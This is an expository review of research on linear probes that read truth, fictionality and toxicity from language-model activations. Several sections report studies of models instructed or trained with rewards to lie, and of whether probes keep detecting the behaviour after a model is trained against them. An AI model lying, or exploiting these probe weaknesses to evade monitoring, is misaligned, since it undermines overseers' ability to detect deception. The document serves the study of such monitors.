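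Retraining measures how the groups lie relative to one another. Suppose each activation is a single number, with invented statements at −2, false ones at 0 and true ones at 2. If the researcher labels both the invented and the true statements "true", the false ones are in the middle and no threshold classifies all three groups correctly. A probe that accepts only the invented statements has a retraction rate of 100%, because it rejects every true one. Now add a second number, and suppose fictional statements are at (0,10), true ones at (2,0) and false ones at (0,0). The score $x + 0.2y$ with a threshold of 1 accepts the true and fictional statements and rejects the false ones, so the verdict on every true statement stays the same. The true and false statements about real cities are in the same positions in both examples, so the retraction rates differ only because of where the third group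 lies.

The 40.6% figure also depends partly on how many sentences of each kind the researchers generated. The first version's noun data had 3,500 invented statements but only 2,469 true ones, so after the relabelling most of the "true" examples were invented. Group size can't explain everything, because the 2,448 fictional noun statements had a much smaller effect.

Low retraction rates mean that a linear probe can group true statements with invented or fictional ones without losing many of the true ones. This is useful for building a detector, but it doesn't show how firmly a model believes anything.

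### Features for known and unknown entities

If familiarity explains the success of "neither" probes, models should have a familiarity signal that doesn't depend on these datasets. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that separate known entities from unknown ones. According to Tamoyan and colleagues, the study counted an entity as known if the model could correctly recall at least three facts about it. Chat models use these same directions when they decline to answer questions about unknown entities.

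Tamoyan and colleagues found the directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels, so researchers have to search for the ones that match a given label. Tamoyan and colleagues did this with a score from Ferrando and colleagues, which is the share of known examples on which a feature is active minus the same share for the other class. A feature that is active on 80% of known examples and 15% of the others scores 0.65.

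The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across four types of entity (films, footballers, cities and songs), because a feature that works only for films can still have a high average. A feature that scores 0.4 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.7 on films but 0.1 on songs. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the features for known facts separated the classes best around layers 6 to 14 of 26. The features for forgotten facts were weaker and less consistent.

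Tamoyan and colleagues studied single facts because a model's familiarity with a name only roughly indicates what it knows. For 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data, the same Gemma model could recall at least one fact and got at least one other wrong. Their probe for known and forgotten facts did about as well on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as on the smaller Gemma 2, and reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The probe uses activations from before the model answers, so it can't have relied on the wording of the answer.

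This suggests that a "neither" probe could use at least two signals, an unfamiliar name and a fact the model is unlikely to recall. Invented names trigger both, but a well-known film with a forgotten director should trigger only the second, so such cases would show which signal the probe relies on. Neither signal amounts to representing that a claim has no truth value, since a claim about the film's director is true or false even if the model can't recall who it was.

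### Asking the model whether something is real

Researchers can also examine the model's answers instead of its activations. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a test from earlier work by Nutter and colleagues. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the text "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of "e", and recorded how likely it was to continue with "real" rather than "fictional". They averaged this probability over three wordings and three system prompts (the instructions placed before a conversation). Their score, reality separation, is the average for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones.

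The test has one set of famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts, and another of invented names, such as the Ondari River. A model needs some information about Hogwarts to recognise it as fictional. But a model that labels every unfamiliar name fictional will do well on the invented names without any information about them, and it would also label an obscure real river fictional. The score for invented names therefore has the same weakness as the "neither" probe's success.

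Sutradhar and Roger tested whether training a model to accept false facts damages its ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. A model trained on thousands of generated documents that treat one false fact as true lost much of this ability. A single model trained on documents about many facts, with each document's fact given in the prompt, kept most of it, for both famous and invented names. Since training on a single false claim can change which entities a model's answers treat as real, a probe for fictional entities may need checking again after such training, even if it worked on the original model.

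### Fiction as a kind of writing

None of this tests whether activations distinguish a novel from a news report. Dies and colleagues' fictional sentences are written in the style of an encyclopedia. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" reads like a reference entry about a cartoon rather than a line from it, so a probe can't rely on the style of a novel to separate it from "The city of Surat is located in India."

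Fiction in the training data affects what language models learn. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) studied BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words and was originally trained on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They compared a version trained on both with one trained on Wikipedia alone, and report that the novels had a significant effect, mostly on how the model generates characters. They studied the model's output, so their results don't show whether a linear probe could identify a passage's genre from the model's activations.

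Such a probe would probably score well, but it might only be detecting style. Roland and So describe an old dispute among literary scholars about what makes a text fiction. Ann Banfield looked for grammatical features, which she called "signposts". Richard Walsh and James Phelan treat fictionality as a way of communicating, which need not be visible in any one sentence. If Banfield is right, a classifier given only the words should do nearly as well as the probe. Walsh and Phelan's view implies that the same sentence could be fiction in one place and not in another, so a stricter experiment would match the style and vary only whether the text is fiction. It might compare novels written as memoirs with real memoirs, or passages of alternate history with passages from history books.

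A probe that perfectly separated fiction from nonfiction would still make mistakes if used to detect truth. It would flag the many accurate sentences in a historical novel as false and miss the false ones in a dishonest memoir.

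## Does a story, a role or a conversation change what the classifier reads?

The text before a sentence changes a truth probe's score for that sentence, sometimes enough to reverse it. Supporting premises raise the score and contradicting ones lower it, but irrelevant text often changes it too. After the model has played a role in a conversation, a probe can score wrong answers on the conversation's topic above right ones. Science-fiction stories and instructions to play a historical figure have had much weaker effects.

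Such a shift may occur because the probe tracks what is true according to the current text, or according to the character the model is playing, while the model's own estimate of the facts stays the same. Or the text may have changed that estimate. A lie detector has to track the model's own estimate, because a swindler's claims are all true according to the swindler's story.

### Premises before the sentence

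Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a fixed sentence, the hypothesis, and recorded how each probe's score for it changed. They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo before and after training to follow instructions. Some sentences describe a picture that the model cannot see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". Others are answers to school science questions, which a model might get right without any premises. The researchers affirmed or denied each premise without rewording it, by adding a phrase after it that marked it as correct or incorrect.

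One logistic-regression probe responded to context even though it was trained on science questions without any premises. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting ones.

To measure the effect of irrelevant text, the researchers replaced the premise with random characters or with an irrelevant sentence. They divided the resulting change in the score by the change that the real premise had caused:

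$$E = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)|}{|p(h;q) - p(h)|}.$$

Here $p(h)$ is the score of the hypothesis alone, $p(h;q)$ its score after the real premise and $p(h;\tilde q)$ its score after the irrelevant text. If the premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it to 0.65, the ratio is 0.5. The table gives the ratios for the science questions in the same model. The third probe, contrast-consistent reflection, uses no labels and looks for a boundary across which each statement is the mirror image of its denial.

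| Probe | Trained without premises: random characters | Trained without premises: irrelevant sentence | Trained with premises: random characters | Trained with premises: irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Contrast-consistent reflection | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

All three probes reacted to text that should have made no difference. Without premises in the training data, random characters moved the logistic-regression probe about as much as real premises did. Training with premises helped, but the ratios of the random-character effect to the real-premise effect stayed above 0.5. The probes may not be the only cause, because a score computed from the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" did no better (ratios of 0.96 and 0.90).

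Denying a premise helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a supporting premise raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the probe tracks what the text asserts, denying the premise should lower the score to 0.5 or below. If the probe tracks the model's own estimate, and the model already accepts the premise, the denial should make no difference.

On the science questions, the logistic-regression probe's average after a denied premise was 0.59, between the two predictions but closer to the first. On the picture descriptions it was 0.71, slightly higher than after an affirmed premise (0.67). The probe was probably responding partly to the words in the descriptions, since any mention of children in water makes "wet" a likely continuation. The 0.71 average can't reflect the model's own estimate of what the pictures show, because the model never saw them.

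Training OLMo to follow instructions made its later layers more sensitive to whether a premise was affirmed or denied. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training leads a model to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, shifting the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction lowered the scores of the hypotheses they supported by up to about ten percentage points. A sentence's score therefore depends partly on where earlier sentences lie along the same direction.

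### How context turns the truth direction

A probe trained on sentences without context may also fail when context is added because the direction that separates true from false has turned. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this change in direction in four chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, using contexts that included fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. They prompted the model to support or to refute each statement, with and without context, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. One of the two answers is true, so subtracting the false answer's activation from the true answer's gives a truth vector for that statement.

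They then compared the vector without context, $v_0$, with the vector in context, $v_c$. They measured the angle $\theta$ between the two and the ratio of their squared lengths, $r = \|v_c\|^2 / \|v_0\|^2$. Together these determine how far apart the true and false answers remain along the old direction:

$$\frac{\|v_c\|\cos\theta}{\|v_0\|} = \sqrt{r}\,\cos\theta.$$

If $r$ is 1.34 and the angle is 60 degrees, the result is 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58. The true and false answers are further apart than before, but their separation along the old direction has shrunk by 42%. That separation disappears at 90 degrees and reverses at larger angles.

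In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. In the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. The angle never reached zero, and after its lowest point it levelled off for most datasets. In every model except SmolLM3, however, it grew again when the context contradicted what the model had learned.

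Length changed less. Across the eight sets of statements, the average ratio $r$ in the last layer ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 for Llama and from 0.85 to 1.18 for Mistral-Nemo.

Some of the turning comes from adding any text, so Adarsh and colleagues also tried random characters, shuffled words and unrelated paragraphs. In Llama's last layer, contradictory context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. For geographical claims with relevant context, the difference was only 1 to 7 degrees. In the two smaller models, relevant context mostly lengthened the vector instead of increasing the angle.

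These angles weight every dimension of the activations equally, like the ordinary cosine similarities that Ying and colleagues criticised. The prompt also specified which answer the model should give, so the vector reflects what the model is about to write as well as what is true.

### Instructions to lie

When a model is told to lie, the true answer and the expected answer differ. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge whether statements were true under an honest, a neutral or a dishonest instruction. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 97% under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly under the dishonest instruction.

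Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each of three instructions to predict the "True" or "False" that the model was supposed to output. In both Llama and Gemma, the probes did best in the middle layers under every instruction. The researchers infer that the factual signal remains and that later layers reverse the answer. But under the dishonest instruction, the expected outputs are the truth labels reversed, and a linear probe can fit reversed labels just as well by changing the sign of its weights. Separate probes therefore can't show whether the truth direction stayed the same, rotated or reversed.

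They also compared the average sparse-autoencoder features under each instruction. The honest and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer of Llama, while the honest and dishonest averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Some of this divergence may come from the wording of the dishonest prompt, which contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that isolates the problem with the labels. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on ally conversations gets the same labels whether the researcher calls them "true value" or "expected answer". With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so

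$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, which means 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so a reversed score isn't evidence that information about the truth has disappeared. However, the second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, and it may only have read a copy of the prompt's value that the model had retained.

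Retraining a probe for each prompt can also create apparent reversals. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Where the retrained probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both classified the ally conversations perfectly.

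### Conversations and stories

Conversations add distance between a claim and the point where a probe reads the activations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

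Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, avoided this difficulty by asking a new yes/no question after each part of a conversation. They gave Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version, each question with "Yes" and again with "No" as its answer, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained a logistic-regression probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summed the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers:

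$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

In a first test, the prompt contained an announcement that it was "opposite day" and two examples of wrong answers. The margin for general facts became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer was expected, so they added opposite-day examples with the correct truth labels to its training data and used the improved probe in the later tests. Jayabahu used the same remedy by training on both allies and rivals.

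| Text before the questions | Margin for questions on its topic |
|---|---|
| A conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness | Became negative |
| The same conversation, held with Gemma itself | Became negative |
| A role-play about chakras in which the model calls itself a god | Became negative |
| An argument between two models about whether they are conscious | Switched back and forth with the side being played |
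| A story about a civilisation inside the sun | Changed very little |
| A story about a conscious model with Gemma's name | Changed somewhat, but much less than after the conversations |

The margin for general facts remained roughly the same after the consciousness and chakras conversations. Gemma's answers showed a similar pattern. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. In Qwen3-14B, Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result, because the model couldn't answer the consciousness questions reliably even without a conversation.

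The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputable, so the chakras conversation is stronger evidence. The opposite-day training makes it less likely that the probe was just following the expected answer. But the probe was trained to ignore only one kind of instruction, and the model may represent the answer that suits a role along a different direction.

### Playing a historical figure

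Other roles changed a probe's scores much less. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They compared statements that are false today but that the person would have believed with false statements the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's data and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

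When a prompt described a person, Llama took on that identity in every test, but the truth scores changed little. For all 15 personas, falsehoods that the person would have believed kept higher scores than other falsehoods. Fine-tuning Llama (training it further) on 300 questions answered in character had a similarly small effect, raising the scores of believed falsehoods by only 0.05.

They also tested the model's behaviour by presenting a false claim as its own statement, one that the person it was playing would have believed, and replying that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama stood by these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that are true today and that the person would have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character.

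Two other kinds of training had larger effects. The first, a longer procedure, trains a model on a written description of a character and on the model's own reflections in that role. It raised Llama's scores for believed falsehoods by 0.12, and Llama then defended those falsehoods 62% of the time. The second trains a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which can make it behave badly far outside that subject. This training raised Llama's scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended false claims of various kinds in 56% of tests and used them in later reasoning in 82%. Because training can rotate the truth direction, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Training a new probe carries the risk that Jayabahu describes, but for the harmful training, the original probe showed equal or larger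 increases.

### A role or a changed estimate?

The argument between two models is good evidence that a probe can track a role. The scores reversed whenever the model changed sides, and nothing in the exchange justified changing an estimate that often. Replaying a script that Gemma had not written had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma.

The story results are evidence against a simpler version of this explanation, in which the probe tracks whatever the preceding text says. If it did, the claim that people live inside the sun should have scored as true after the story about them. The model's own part in the conversation seems to matter more than the content. That may also explain why the prompts about historical figures had so little effect, since they mainly described a person, while in the chakras role-play the model made the disputed claims itself. But the conversations and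 stories differed in topic as well as form, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few of each.

If a model's estimate of what is true has changed, the change should persist after the role ends. The model should defend the claim when challenged and rely on it in questions that do not mention it. On these tests, the narrow harmful training comes closest to changing the model's estimate, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in character does not change it. But a model that training had left permanently in character might defend and apply the character's beliefs in the same way.

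Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user called the conversation an evaluation and the model criticised its own earlier answers. The margin moved back towards the right answers but did not become positive. This could mean that part of the estimate had changed, or that one turn was not enough to end the role. Asking Sturgeon and colleagues' challenges and follow-up questions after the same conversation, and scoring them with a single fixed probe, would help to distinguish these explanations.

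## Can a classifier tell toxic text from harmless text?

A linear probe can separate comments labelled toxic from comments labelled harmless with more than 90% accuracy, even in a model as small as GPT-2 medium. But in at least one version of the usual data, about 90% of the comments are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be nearly as accurate. Toxicity labels are also less reliable than truth labels because they record readers' judgements, and automatic scorers trained on such judgements often give conflicting results.

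### Where the labels come from

Most toxicity probes are trained on comments released by Jigsaw, the team behind Google's automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective API. In the best-known Jigsaw set, annotators marked Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, with subcategories such as insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate. Studies use the name Jigsaw for datasets of very different sizes. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 63,978 comments, of which 6,090 are toxic, while Lee and colleagues used one nearly nine times as large.

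Civil Comments is a collection of about 2 million public comments from online discussions. Each comment's score is the share of annotators who called it toxic. With a cut-off of 0.5, a comment that four out of ten annotators found toxic is labelled harmless, and one that six found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. A probe trained on these labels therefore gets no information about which comments the annotators disagreed on.

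Researchers who study toxicity in a model's output usually start from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 prompts for the model to complete. In the standard procedure, the model writes 25 completions per prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and researchers report the chance that at least one is toxic. If each completion has a 2% chance of being toxic, that figure is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Many studies use only the "challenge" subset, 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text.

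The choice of scorer affects the results. Lee and colleagues used Perspective API and measured an average toxicity of 0.453 for GPT-2 medium on the challenge prompts. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.545 for the same model using Detoxify, a publicly available classifier. Differences in how the two groups generated the text may account for part of the gap.

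Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, compared scorers directly. Google can change Perspective API without notice, so they wanted a fixed replacement, and they measured how well seven public classifiers agreed with it. Their measure was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two scorers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a text. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

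| Data the classifier learned from | Texts it flagged as toxic | Kappa with Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments, 2018 to 2020 | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 75.6% | 0.47 |
| Thirteen datasets combined | 17.1% | 0.15 |
| Hate speech (hate_speech18) | 18.6% | 0.13 |
| Multilingual hate speech (MLMA) | 87.8% | 0.12 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 37.5% | 0.09 |
| Abusive behaviour on Twitter | 6.0% | 0.01 |

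Perspective API flagged 55.7% of the texts. For the classifier in the first row, chance agreement is 0.557 × 0.412 + 0.443 × 0.588, or about 0.49, so a kappa of 0.66 means that it agreed with Perspective API on about 83% of the texts. The classifier in the last row agreed on fewer than half. The first-row classifier is the only one of the seven trained on Jigsaw's data, so it may agree most with Perspective API because the two share an idea of toxicity and make the same mistakes. It had an AUROC of 0.98, so a classifier can do very well by one standard and still disagree with another scorer on about one text in six.

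A probe trained on labels from one of these scorers learns to reproduce that scorer's biases. Suau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Perspective API raises many false alarms and is very sensitive to swear words and to words for social identities. A probe that reproduced those errors would score higher on Perspective's labels than one that avoided them.

More recent studies add scorers that cover more kinds of harm. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) rated model outputs with two safety classifiers and report that using a single evaluator systematically underestimates toxicity. The classifiers also cover violence, self-harm and privacy violations, so "toxic" in their results means more than insulting language. When some of their edits to the models raised the measured toxicity, Beniwal and Singh suspected that the classifiers were flagging refusals.

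### Probes on text that the model reads

Lee and colleagues trained their probe on the residual stream in GPT-2 medium's last layer, averaged over all the tokens in each comment. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out comments.

How good that is depends on the share of toxic comments. In the Jigsaw set that Shaik and colleagues describe, 90.5% of the comments are harmless. If the same were true of Lee and colleagues' larger set, 95 of every 1,000 comments would be toxic. A probe that caught 50 of those 95 and wrongly flagged 15 harmless comments would have an accuracy of 94% and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.61, even though it missed nearly half of the toxic comments.

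Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 medium, and all four probes were more than 91% accurate on test comments. The same caution applies even more strongly here, because if the classes were as unbalanced as in the smaller set, a classifier that never flagged anything would be nearly 91% accurate.

Comparing the probes with the model's vocabulary gives better evidence that they detect toxicity. A model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its last residual-stream vector with an output vector for each token. Researchers can substitute a probe's direction for the residual-stream vector and list the tokens with the highest products. For GPT-2 medium, five of the top six tokens are obscenities or obscene insults. For Mistral-7B, all six are obscene. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top six are two obscenities, "dirty", "en", "kommen"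 and "iyah", so the claim that the probes mostly correspond to toxic words is weaker for that model.

Lee and colleagues then looked for parts of GPT-2 medium that point in the same direction as the probe. When neuron $i$ adds its vector $v_i$, multiplied by its activation $m_i$, to the residual stream $x$, the probability of a token $w$ with output vector $e_w$ satisfies

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

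If $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ is 2, the neuron multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The researchers picked the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe and listed the tokens each one promotes most. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Several of these words are insulting but not obscene, so the vectors near the probe cover more than swear words.

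Lee and colleagues found these vectors without having to label them. They trained the probe on comments that the model read, and the vectors closest to it promote toxic words when the model writes. This connects how the model reads toxic text to how it writes it. But they searched nearly 100,000 vectors for the ones that resembled a direction already close to obscene tokens, so finding some that promote such tokens is partly a result of the search.

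Yang and colleagues used the probe to measure what every neuron contributes. Because the feed-forward block's output is a sum over neurons, its component along the probe's direction $W$ splits into one term for each:

$$c_i = m_i\, \frac{v_i \cdot W}{\|W\|}.$$

If a neuron's vector has a component of 0.5 along the direction and its activation is 3, it contributes 1.5 towards "toxic". If the component is −0.4, the neuron contributes −0.8 when its activation is 2 but +0.2 when its activation is −0.5. So a neuron pushes towards toxicity when its component and activation have the same sign, and away from it when their signs differ.

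They computed each neuron's contribution to toxicity before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, here harmless and toxic continuations. They averaged the activations over 20 generated tokens for each challenge prompt. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, so the net reduction was modest. Copying the new activations of only the 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the total drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues had attributed the drop mainly to such neurons.

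Yang and colleagues measured these contributions against a probe for the last layer, even for neurons many layers earlier. Their formula counts what a neuron adds directly to the residual stream but not how later blocks respond to it. By this measure, the net changes in roughly the first ten layers were negligible, though that may be partly because the formula leaves out these later effects.

### Probes on text that the model writes

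Detecting an insult in the model's input is a different task from detecting that the model is about to write one. For example, a polite reply to an abusive comment contains no abuse, although its context does. A monitor for a chatbot's output therefore needs a probe trained on the chatbot's own text.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, built probes of this kind for Gemma-3-1B. They used the base model because the instruction-tuned version barely produced toxic replies. Each prompt was the words "Respond to the following user comment" followed by a comment from Civil Comments with a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The model wrote up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and they averaged its activations over those tokens, leaving out the prompt. A RoBERTa classifier scored the text of each reply, and replies that scored 0.5 or more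 counted as toxic. They trained one probe at each layer on 500 replies and kept the one at layer 20, which had the best AUROC on separate validation data.

Every prompt was toxic, so a probe could not succeed by detecting that the prompt came from the toxic part of the dataset. It might still have relied on how abusive the prompt was, because more abusive prompts probably draw more toxic replies and the activations over the reply also carry information about the prompt. Comparing toxic and harmless replies to the same prompt would rule this out.

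The labels come from a program given only the reply's text, so the probe can at best match that program. Wehner and Fritz accept this limit. They chose toxicity because it is easy to check, and they treat it as a trial run for probes that detect deception, which is hard to judge from the text alone.

Wehner and Fritz mainly tested whether probes keep working when a model is trained against them. Their results are tentative because they ran each experiment with one random seed. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, held-out probes, meaning those not used in the training, had an AUROC of 0.957 on the model's replies. After preference training in which the RoBERTa classifier chose the preferred replies, held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.866, and new probes trained on the resulting model's activations reached only 0.770. When ten probes chose the preferred replies, the corresponding AUROCs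 were 0.994 and 0.992. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to satisfy probes favors keeping the distinction that the probes rely on. The model trained with the classifier wrote toxic replies to only 11% of test prompts, which leaves few positive examples for evaluating a probe.

A label for a whole reply doesn't identify the tokens responsible. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, label individual tokens in text that the model has written. They took 2,000 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.5 from RealToxicityPrompts, had each model continue them, and scored each complete continuation $y$ with a toxicity classifier $s$. Then they removed or masked one token at a time and scored the text again. A token counts as toxic if its absence lowers the score by at least a fixed amount:

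$$s(y) - s(y^{(-t)}) \ge \delta.$$

Suppose a continuation scores 0.90, removing "idiot" lowers the score to 0.20, and removing "the" lowers it to 0.89. With a threshold of 0.3, "idiot" is labeled toxic and "the" isn't. The method takes account of context, since removing the same word may lower the score in one sentence and not in another. But if a sentence contains two insults and either is enough for a high score, removing one at a time barely changes the score, so neither is labeled toxic. The method may also miss an insult spread over a whole phrase for the same reason.

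For each toxic token, they keep the final-layer activation from which the model predicted that token. This activation reflects the model's state before it writes a toxic word, whereas Lee and colleagues average activations over a toxic comment the model has already read.

Singh and colleagues don't train a probe on these activations. They compute how the log-probability of the toxic token would change if the activation $h$ changed slightly. When a linear layer maps $h$ to the token scores, this gradient is

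$$g = u_y - \sum_w p_w u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$ and $p_w$ its predicted probability. In words, it is the toxic token's output vector minus the average output vector the model currently predicts. They scale every gradient to length 1, stack them into a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the stack. These directions form the toxicity subspace.

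The formula implies that the subspace mostly reflects the output vectors of toxic words. Singh and colleagues built it without comparing toxic tokens to harmless ones, so it might include directions that promote informal or emphatic words in general. They tested it only by removing it during generation, which lowered toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B. They did not test whether position in the subspace separates toxic from harmless text.

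### Single neurons, layers or a subspace

Some researchers have asked whether a single neuron can replace a probe. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless Jigsaw sentences through models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. For each neuron, they used its highest response to any token in a sentence, taken before the non-linearity, as the sentence's toxicity score. The AUROC of these scores measures how well the neuron separates toxic from harmless sentences without training a classifier. *SGM* (2025) reuses this score for models that process images as well as text.

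Their paper gives the scores indirectly, through the factor by which it weakens each neuron with an AUROC above 0.5:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5) = 2\,(1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_m).$$

The smallest factors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the best neurons had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90. Chance can't explain scores this high. With 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Mistral-7B has about a million of the tested units, and the best of a million unrelated ones should reach only about 0.57. Mistral-7B had the best single neuron, and GPT2-XL, the smallest model, had the weakest top neuron. The two largest models had more neurons above 0.5, but their best neurons were no better.

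Shaik and colleagues reject the idea that these neurons are toxicity experts. They computed the same kind of score for four language models on the Jigsaw data and counted how many neurons still scored above a threshold as they raised it.

| Model | AUROC above 0.50 | Above 0.52 | Above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.1% | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| BART | 19.9% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 18.6% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
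| Mistral | 23.0% | 16.3% | 9.5% |

Many neurons that pass a threshold of 0.5 thus fail a slightly stricter one, which is what they mean by calling neurons unstable. This is a persuasive objection to the threshold, since half of all useless neurons would pass 0.5 by luck. It is a weaker objection to using single neurons, because a few can be good detectors even if most are poor.

At least three quarters of the neurons in the table score below 0.5, so they respond less strongly to toxic comments than to harmless ones. If most neurons had nothing to do with toxicity, about half should score above 0.5. Comment length could be part of the reason if toxic comments tend to be shorter, because a neuron then has fewer tokens over which to reach a high maximum. A score below 0.5 is still informative, so counting only neurons above 0.5 misses every detector that responds less to toxic text.

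Shaik and colleagues propose whole layers as a better unit than neurons. They divide a layer's activations into two groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation to the nearer of two centres without using labels, and check how well the groups match the toxic and harmless comments. The average AUROC was 0.633 on Jigsaw, against 0.547 for neurons, and 0.610 against 0.569 on ToxiCN, a set of Chinese social-media posts. Because two clusters give only one threshold, the AUROC equals the average of the share of toxic comments and the share of harmless comments classified correctly. A score of 0.633 is low for a detector, but it measures how strongly the activations group by toxicity when no labels are used. A trained probe can use a direction that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so the 0.633 doesn't contradict the accuracies above 91%.

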